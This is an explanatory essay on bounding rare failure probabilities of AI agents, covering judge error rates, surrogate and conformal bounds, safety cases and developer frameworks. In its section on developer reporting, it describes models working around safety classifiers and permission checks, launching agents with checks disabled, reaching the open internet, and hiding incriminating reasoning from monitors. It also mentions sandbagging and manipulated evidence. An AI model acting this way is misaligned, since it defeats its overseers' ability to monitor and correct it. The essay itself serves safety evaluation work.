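The correction also assumes that the error rates apply to the model being tested. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines the effect of measuring them on one model and reusing them for another. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, s − e was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. Applying one model's error rates to both models in a comparison produced a confident but wrong ranking.

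Fiedler recommends reporting s − e for each model, since a small value makes the correction unstable. When failures are rare, the correction can fail even if s − e is large. In the example above, s − e was 0.90, but the correction failed because the false-alarm rate was ten times p.

### Bounds that use a surrogate

*Credible Intervals for Probability of Failure with Gaussian Processes*, by Sorokin and Rao, starts from the share of the input distribution that the surrogate predicts will fail, p̂. This estimate can't be off by more than the share of inputs that the surrogate misclassifies. Under the Gaussian process, the expected size of that share is

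E = ∫ Φ(−|μ(u)|/σ(u)) φ(u) du.

By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20 times its mean. The absolute error of p̂ has mean E, so p̂ ± 20E, cut off at 0 and 1, is a 95% credible interval. This holds however the tests are chosen.

The factor of 20 makes the interval wide. If the surrogate in the running example predicts g correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimate is 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ and the interval runs from 0 to 2.5 × 10⁻³. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the interval runs from 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ to 5.5 × 10⁻⁴. Sorokin and Rao found that their intervals contained the true value in every benchmark, and that the actual error was usually at least ten times smaller than the interval allowed. The lowest failure probability in these benchmarks was 0.0074, so they don't show how well the method works for rare failures. The method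 assumes that g is deterministic and drawn from the chosen Gaussian process, and Sorokin and Rao warn that the results depend heavily on the kernel and the prior mean.

Auffray, Barbillon and Marin (2011), in *Bounding rare event probabilities in computer experiments*, rely less on the surrogate by keeping half of the budget to check it:

1. Use the first half of the tests to fit a Gaussian process.
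2. Mark as suspect every input whose predicted g is less than three standard deviations above zero, and use the surrogate to calculate the probability P_S that a random input is suspect.
3. Run the other half of the tests on random suspect inputs, and calculate an upper confidence bound b on the share that fail.
4. Calculate c, the probability that an input is not suspect but fails anyway, according to the surrogate.

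The upper bound on p is then

b × P_S + c/β,

which holds with probability 1 − α − β, where α is the error allowed in step 3 and β the error allowed for failures outside the suspect region.

The method was tested on a function with two inputs and a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁴. With 100 runs and a 98% confidence level, counting failures would usually give a bound of 0.038. The median bound from the surrogate method was 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ when an adaptive rule chose some of the tests in the first half, and 1.6 × 10⁻³ when the tests were spread out. All 300 bounds were above the true value. When credible bounds were instead taken directly from functions simulated from the Gaussian process, some were slightly too low and one was 0.30.

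Their real application was estimating the risk that a load released from a fighter aircraft hits the aircraft, with 26 uncertain variables. For one set of release conditions, the surrogate's risk estimate was so close to zero that the method classified the release as totally safe without running the second half of the tests. The classification was correct, but the surrogate was overconfident. In 10,000 extra simulations for each set of conditions, about 5% of results were more than three standard deviations from the prediction, compared with the 0.27% expected from a correct surrogate. The worst errors were in the runs with the most dangerous scores under the conditions classified as totally safe.

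Snell and Griffiths do without a surrogate of the input space. Instead, they derive conformal prediction as a form of Bayesian quadrature. They sort the n observed losses from smallest to largest. The expected loss is the area under the curve that gives the loss at each quantile, and each observation is one point on that curve at an unknown position. For independent draws, the gaps U₁, …, Uₙ₊₁ between these positions follow a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1, whatever the losses look like. If every gap takes the larger of the losses at its two ends, and the last gap takes the largest possible loss B, the expected loss is at most

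L⁺ = U₁ℓ₍₁₎ + … + Uₙℓ₍ₙ₎ + Uₙ₊₁B.

The 95% quantile of L⁺ is the upper bound. The method assumes that deployment inputs are independent draws from the same distribution as the tests, and that no loss can exceed B.

If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, 300 clean runs make L⁺ equal to the last gap, whose 95% quantile is 0.0099, the same bound that counting failures gives. Graded severity scores don't lower this bound, because the last gap is always assigned the worst possible loss and the method doesn't use low scores as evidence about untested inputs. The bound also doesn't include prior beliefs about p itself, so someone who was nearly certain beforehand that the agent fails on 2% of tasks should not accept it as a credible bound.

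The approach is more useful for showing that average loss can stay below a limit even when many individual trials exceed it. An evaluator who tests one agent once needs a guarantee that applies to that evaluation. In a simulation with ten observations, Snell and Griffiths used a standard conformal method to keep the expected loss below 0.4. The loss averaged 0.34 over 10,000 trials, but it was above 0.4 in 21% of them. With their own 95% bound, the loss exceeded 0.4 in only 0.11% of trials, but the choices were much more cautious.

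### A report for the running example

The evaluator first states the agent's version, its tools and instructions, the definition of failure, and the input distribution, in which time pressure and clarity are independent and standard normal. The evaluator then reports how the 300 runs were divided. The first 100 were on tasks drawn at random, and none failed. An adaptive search chose 50 more tasks near the predicted boundary, and a surrogate fitted to all 150 runs has a standard deviation of 0.1. About one task in 1,000 is suspect by the definition of Auffray and colleagues. The last 150 runs were on suspect tasks drawn at random, and 50 failed.

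| Result | Value | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free 95% upper bound | 0.030 | The 100 random runs are independent draws from the stated distribution, and the judge misses no failures |
| The same bound if the judge catches 86% of failures | 0.034 | Real failures are no harder to catch than staged ones |
| Surrogate-based estimate | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | Almost no failures lie outside the suspect region |
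| Surrogate-based 95% upper bound | 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ | The surrogate's stated uncertainty is correct |
| The same bound if the surrogate's standard deviations should be twice as large | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | The kernel is otherwise suitable |
| Surrogate-based estimate for an average time pressure of 1 | 6.3 × 10⁻³ | The surrogate is also accurate for these tasks |

The two main bounds differ by a factor of about 70 because one relies on the surrogate and the other does not. If all 300 runs had been chosen at random, the model-free bound would have been 0.0099, but no runs would have been left to study the boundary.

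In the earlier variant where unclear instructions cause a sudden failure, the same procedure would typically give a surrogate-based upper bound of 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, which is below the true probability of 3.4 × 10⁻⁴. The model-free bound of 0.030 would still be correct, so a reader who doubts that near misses precede every kind of failure can use it instead.

### How two developers report rare behaviour

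OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95% confidence intervals for its tests against known jailbreaks. For rare misbehaviour by coding agents, its safety overview instead compares two models. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

A ratio of flags is hard to interpret without the judge's error rates. If half of Sol's flags were false alarms and the judge raised the same number of false alarms on Astra, none of Astra's flags would be real. But the judge might also miss more of Astra's misbehaviour. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which could make its misbehaviour harder to catch for a judge that reads the reasoning. A few days after publication, OpenAI added a warning that the absence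 of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rarely launched other agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That figure has a clear denominator and comes from real internal use, but it counts only the cases that the monitoring caught. Anthropic also reports finding no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and no overtly malicious actions. To turn this absence of cases into an upper bound, readers would need to know the number of completions and the share of such behaviour that the monitoring catches.

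Anthropic used a two-stage search after four incidents in which Claude reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four is a useful check, but even if the incidents were independent, it would show with 95% confidence only that the search catches at least 47% of similar cases. All four came from the same partner's misconfigured tests, so they are weaker evidence than four unrelated incidents would be.

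## What the estimates can and cannot support in a safety case

A failure probability of 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ is not enough to decide whether to deploy the agent. The decision also depends on how many tasks it will do, how bad a failure would be, and whether the assumptions behind the number hold. A *safety case* combines all of this in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) recounts that Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and that car makers, hospitals and the armed forces have since adopted them too. Serious work on safety cases for frontier AI began in 2024.

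### Claims, arguments and evidence

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, work through an example safety case whose top claim is that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. For new types of attack, which nobody can test for in advance, the developer claims that it would need at most seven days to detect the attack and take the model offline. This claim is divided into three smaller ones: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five, and the model is offline one day later. The evidence for the last claim is a successful test of the shutdown procedure.

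Each step also needs a *side-claim*, which explains why the step is valid. For example, the shutdown test is good evidence only if it resembled a real emergency. A *defeater* is a reason to doubt any part of the case. For example, staff might not follow the procedure under pressure.

A failure probability enters a safety case as evidence for a claim about behaviour. In the running example, the claim could be that the agent fails on at most one in 1,000 of a customer's tasks, and the evidence could be the surrogate-based upper bound of 4.3 × 10⁻⁴. This step needs at least four side-claims:

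- The customer's tasks follow the stated input distribution.
- The judge recognises failures.
- The surrogate has not missed a failure region.
- The customer will use the version that the evaluator tested.

Tests of the agent can't establish whether one failure in 1,000 tasks is acceptable. British safety regulation requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so a developer who could cheaply halve the failure probability should do so even if that probability is already below a target.

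### How much confidence the whole case deserves

Barrett and colleagues assess their example with *Assurance 2.0*, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby. The developer builds a logically valid argument, searches for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) and tries to resolve them, then decides whether the remaining doubts are acceptable. Probabilities are assigned only after the logic has been checked.

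Those probabilities measure confidence that a claim is true, even if the claim itself contains a probability. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster whose sunny forecasts turn out right 95% of the time, where the 95% describes the forecaster's reliability rather than the weather.

Assurance 2.0 also addresses how much each piece of evidence adds, which can be measured as the difference between confidence in the claim before and after seeing the evidence. In the conservative Bayesian example, 300 clean runs raised the guaranteed confidence from 0.90 to 0.92, so nearly all of the final confidence was there before the tests.

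Evidence supports a claim most strongly when it would be surprising if the claim were false. Suppose an evaluator is 90% confident in a claim, and more tests of the same kind would certainly come out clean if it is true but would also have an 80% chance of coming out clean if it is false. A clean result would raise confidence only to 92%. Passing a different kind of check, with a 95% chance of a pass if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false, would raise confidence from 90% to 98%.

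An evaluator can combine the parts of a case by multiplying the confidence in each, which assumes that the parts are independent. Alternatively, the evaluator can add up the doubts (1 minus each confidence) and subtract the total from 1, which gives a lower bound even if the doubts are related. Barrett and colleagues tried both methods on the seven-day claim, with made-up confidences of 0.6 to 0.9 for its seven parts. Multiplying gave 0.17. The doubts added up to 1.5, so the lower bound was 0. With either method, 95% confidence in the claim required about 99.3% confidence in every part, and the claim was only a fragment of a full case.

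The running example has the same difficulty. Suppose the evaluator is 80% confident that the surrogate has missed no failure region, is 95% confident in each of the other three side-claims, and treats the 95% bound as a 95% probability. Multiplying these gives 65% confidence that the agent fails on at most one task in 1,000. The evaluator could instead use only the 100 random runs, which support the claim that the agent fails on at most 3% of tasks. Removing the surrogate raises confidence to 81%, but the bound on the failure rate is 30 times higher.

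Such calculations are only as accurate as the probabilities put into them. To estimate these in a repeatable way, Barrett and colleagues asked 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, each playing a different expert, for estimates over several rounds. The panel gave most of the defeaters in the cyber case a 62% to 73% chance of being valid, but gave only a 19% chance to a model scheming to get around fine-tuning. Repeating the procedure ten times changed the answers by only a few percentage points, but this consistency doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes.

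Multiplication can also give a more thorough argument a lower result, because every extra claim with any doubt attached lowers the product. Practitioners are sceptical of such numbers. In 19 interviews cited by Barrett and colleagues, 13 people had a negative view of quantifying confidence and only one had a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using the results to compare arguments or find weak points, not as absolute probabilities. The calculation is useful for finding weak points in the running example, where it shows that the possibility of a missed region is the doubt most worth reducing.

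### When doubt about the method outweighs its result

For very small probabilities, even slight doubt about the method can matter more than the estimate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe X only on the assumption that the argument behind it, A, is sound. The overall probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

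Suppose a surrogate gives a failure probability of 10⁻⁶. The evaluator thinks there is a 1% chance that the method is unsound, in which case the failure probability would be 10⁻³. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁶ × 0.99 + 10⁻³ × 0.01 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

The total failure probability is 11 times the surrogate's estimate, and about 91% of it comes from the possibility that the method is unsound. Reducing the surrogate's estimate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ would lower the total by only 9%. To claim a failure probability of 1 in 100 million, the evaluator would have to be at least 99.999% sure that the method is sound.

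The effect is much smaller for larger probabilities. The same doubts would raise the running example's estimate of 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ only to 3.5 × 10⁻⁴.

A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide possible flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers understood the physics, but their model left out reactions involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. An evaluator whose input distribution leaves out a dangerous type of task also makes a model error.

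A flaw in a safety argument doesn't always mean that the risk is large, so the risk given a flaw also needs an estimate. For example, a safety analysis for a particle collider put the risk of a disaster that would destroy the Earth below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. The collider had been running for five years when other researchers noticed that the argument ignored a selection effect, because nobody would be alive to observe such a disaster. The corrected bound was even lower, below 10⁻¹² per year.

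When an estimate is close to zero, doubt about the method raises the total probability, because almost any alternative value is higher. Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, such doubt could just as well lower an estimate. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the reasoning about near-zero estimates to a physicist's spoken estimate of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. The same objection applies to the Alignment Research Center's illustrative calculation with 20 independent features, which also gave 10⁻⁴⁰.

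A second argument that can hold when the first one fails reduces doubt but can't remove it completely. A surrogate and subset simulation don't provide this if they rely on the same judge, because a judge that misses failures would invalidate both. Random runs help more, because if the surrogate is wrong but the judge is reliable, 300 random runs without a detected failure still make a failure probability far above 1% unlikely. This limits the size of the second term in the formula.

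### Sorting the claims

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) lists the kinds of claims that developers publish, including that a model lacks a dangerous capability, that safeguards are adequate, that the evaluations justify a release, and that the remaining risk is acceptable. A few hundred expensive tests can contribute to the evidence for all of these claims, but on their own they can support only narrower ones.

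| Claim | Can a few hundred tests support it? | Main condition or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A defined behaviour has a probability below a stated bound | Yes | Fixed input distribution, known judge errors, same version in deployment |
| One version is safer than another | Often | Same tasks and judge for both, and scores that track danger |
| Certain tasks should be tested next | Yes | A surrogate good enough to rank candidates |
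| No unknown failure region exists | No | Nothing links the tested tasks to a narrow trigger |
| Determined attackers will not succeed | No | Attackers adapt to the safeguards |
| The probability is far below any that the method has been checked on | No | Doubt about the method dominates |

Comparing versions is easier than estimating p, because many errors affect both versions alike. Suppose an update makes the agent fail at a time pressure of 3 instead of 3.5, and the evaluator runs both versions on the same 150 random tasks. There is an 80% chance that neither version fails on any task, so counting failures would usually show no difference. But the new version's g is lower by 0.5 on about 80 of the tasks, which is easy to detect. The evaluator can conclude that failures from time pressure have become more likely, but still needs a surrogate to estimate how much more likely.

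Choosing the next test is the least demanding use of the estimates, because an error in the surrogate wastes only a run, while the same error in a safety case could produce false reassurance.

The claims in the last three rows are more disputed.

**Unknown failure regions.** A developer can claim that a good enough search would probably have found failures of a stated kind, but not that there are none left to find. If several different search methods find every planted failure and nothing else, and earlier models have gone through billions of conversations without this kind of catastrophe, it is reasonable to argue that a large undiscovered region resembling the planted ones is unlikely. The argument is weak for narrow triggers and for failures that depend on new abilities, since neither the planted failures nor the earlier models represent them. Surrogates can also miss an entire failure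 region in benchmark problems and still satisfy their own stopping rule.

**Determined attackers.** A developer can measure how often a fixed red team succeeds, and a skilled team's failure can be strong evidence that a system is hard to attack. Anthropic plans to improve its internal red team until it finds potential jailbreaks better than all the participants in its bug bounty programme together, which would at least test the team against outsiders. But a red team's result applies only to the attackers who took part and the techniques they knew. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company cannot give guarantees against "continually adaptive attackers". A measurement of the effort an attack takes is useful in a safety case, as long as nobody presents it as a probability that attacks will fail.

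**Very low rates.** Small probabilities can be known in principle. Ord and colleagues repeat the point that nobody could run a lottery without correctly predicting probabilities below one in a million, and structural reliability methods have matched reference values below 10⁻⁷. But the mechanism of a lottery is known, and engineers can check an estimate for a simulated truss by running a very large number of further simulations. For realistic AI behaviour, estimates have been compared with deployment only down to rates of about one in 200,000 messages. Even 100,000 prompts without a failure are weak evidence about rates below Kaur's boundary of roughly 1.4 × 10⁻⁵.

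Ord and colleagues suggest testing a method's predictions on smaller, more common disasters. For example, an evaluator could forecast how often an agent deletes a temporary file without permission, then compare the forecast with deployment logs. If the forecast is wrong, the evaluator should not trust the same method's forecast for deleted databases. An accurate forecast would give the method some support, though the agent might delete databases for a different reason than it deletes temporary files.

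Decision-makers still have reason to consider rough estimates. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk management often has to use imprecise and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either. A rough estimate of 1% can be a good reason to delay a deployment, since it needs to be right only to within a factor of ten or so. But a rough estimate of 10⁻⁸ could be wrong by a factor of 10,000 without any test revealing it, so it is a poor reason to go ahead.

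### Nominal probabilities in engineering

Structural engineers usually use tiny failure probabilities to compare designs rather than to predict failures. The European standard EN 1990 sets a target reliability index of 3.8 for ordinary buildings over 50 years, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 7 × 10⁻⁵. The standard cautions that this may not match the actual failure rate, which depends heavily on human error that the calculation leaves out. Code writers mainly use the index to set safety factors. They calculate it for existing designs that have performed well for decades, then choose safety factors that give new designs a similar value. If the calculation is off by the same proportion for old and new designs, the comparison is still valid.

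Aviation regulators derived their best-known safety target from accident records. They started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of those accidents to aircraft systems. They then divided the resulting 10⁻⁷ among an assumed 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, which left 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each. Manufacturers can support such figures for hardware with data on how often components fail. For software, the DO-178C standard instead sets a level of rigour for development and checking, and does not require a measured failure rate.

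The functional safety standard IEC 61508 similarly distinguishes random hardware faults from design faults, including those in software. At its highest level, a continuously operating safety function may have between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. Engineers calculate this rate for random hardware faults and deal with design faults through prescribed development methods. Barrett and colleagues describe reliance on such standards as an *indirect* way to support a probability.

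AI developers could also use failure probabilities as nominal values. A developer might calculate p for every release under one fixed distribution of tasks and require that it never rise. But a nominal value is a good guide to acceptable risk only if someone has calibrated it against experience, and there is little experience with AI. Building codes can draw on decades of experience with similar beams and generations of wind and snow measurements. A new AI model may have abilities that its predecessor from a few months earlier lacked, and there is no agreed distribution of tasks for an AI agent. Unlike buildings, AI systems also face opponents who search for the exact inputs that will make them fail.

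Frontier AI has no equivalent of DO-178C, so developers must decide how much assurance is enough. Comparing forecasts with actual rates after release, as Williams and colleagues did, is a first step towards calibration, but only for behaviour common enough to appear in deployment.

A reliability index also depends on the period or number of tasks it covers. The running example's agent has an index of about 3.4 for a single task. That is not far below the target for a building, but the building's target covers 50 years.

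### What regulators and companies ask for

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to requiring a failure probability. Developers who sign it commit to estimating the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. The Code allows quantitative estimates, such as a percentage range, or qualitative ones, such as "moderate". Developers decide whether a risk is acceptable by comparing the model with risk tiers that they define themselves, mainly in terms of capabilities. They must add a safety margin for uncertainty and state the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold.

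That last requirement suits the methods described here. For instance, the surrogate-based bound in the running example would no longer hold if average time pressure rose or the developer updated the agent.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers risks such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI estimates probability and severity using written descriptions of what a model can do, called tiers. For loss of control, for example, a Tier 2 model can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. Whether a model has reached a tier is a judgement based on all the evidence. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule out that the model had, which adds an unquantified safety margin. Its separate *Preparedness Framework* requires that risks be "sufficiently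 minimized" before it deploys a highly capable model.

The version of Anthropic's policy effective from July 2026 recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each capability threshold. For AI systems with access to sensitive assets, the argument should show that they will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that earlier versions committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. The current policy recommends these arguments to the whole industry, but Anthropic does not commit to making them regardless of what its competitors do.

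The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024. Its researchers have written example arguments, including the cyber template that Barrett and colleagues extended. The template's top claim refers to "unacceptable" risk without giving a figure.

None of these acceptance rules sets a maximum failure probability. A maximum would let outsiders check whether a developer had met its own standard, and would make it harder for the developer to lower that standard quietly. But developers choose the input distribution, the judge and often the prior, so a limit of 10⁻⁶ could favour whoever made the most convenient assumptions. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. A more defensible rule for now would require developers to publish a model-free bound alongside any lower estimate,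 and to state the assumptions that account for the difference.

### Evidence from outside the tests

Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for AI rely too much on testing finished models. Aircraft are safe mainly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and test flights are only part of the argument that they are safe. The first step in safety engineering is to remove the hazard if possible. An agent without permission to delete the production database can't delete it directly, however unusual the task, even if the agent recognises tests and behaves better in them. The evaluator then has to show that the permission system works and that the agent can't get round it, which is usually easier than estimating a rate of one in a million.

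A developer can also restrict the system's inputs instead of making a difficult estimate. In the running example, suppose a person handles every task with a time pressure above 3 or a clarity below −3. This affects only 0.27% of tasks but prevents every failure. It works only if the developer knows that these two features matter and can measure them. If the system underestimates a task's time pressure by more than half a unit, the task could still cause a failure.

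Monitoring can limit the harm from failures that nobody predicted. If a monitor stops 90% of the agent's catastrophic actions in time, the rate of completed catastrophes falls from 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.4 × 10⁻⁵. The 90% has to be measured on failures like those that occur in deployment, because the unusual tasks that cause the agent to fail may also cause the monitor to miss the failure.

A gradual release provides more data than any affordable test. In the running example, a monitored trial of 10,000 real tasks would produce 3.4 failures on average, so the developer would probably learn that the problem exists. Finding the problem this way is reasonable if backups can restore a deleted database, but not if the failure would be irreversible.

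Behavioural tests leave open whether a model would act differently outside them, and evidence about the model itself can help answer that. A developer may be able to show that a model cannot carry out a sabotage plan, in which case its intentions matter less. That argument weakens as models become more capable, and Anthropic's policy then calls for combining monitoring, restricted access and code review with evidence that models have no tendency to deceive or sabotage. Anthropic also intends to use interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, in its alignment assessments. It warns in the policy that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments, and that developers would then have to consider whether those systems had manipulated the evidence.

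Some hazards will remain unknown whatever the developer does. Barrett and colleagues found that monitoring for new kinds of attack is itself uncertain, because nobody can be sure of detecting something they can't describe. They suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover. For the agent in the running example, that could mean backups it cannot access and a shutdown procedure that staff have practised under realistic pressure.
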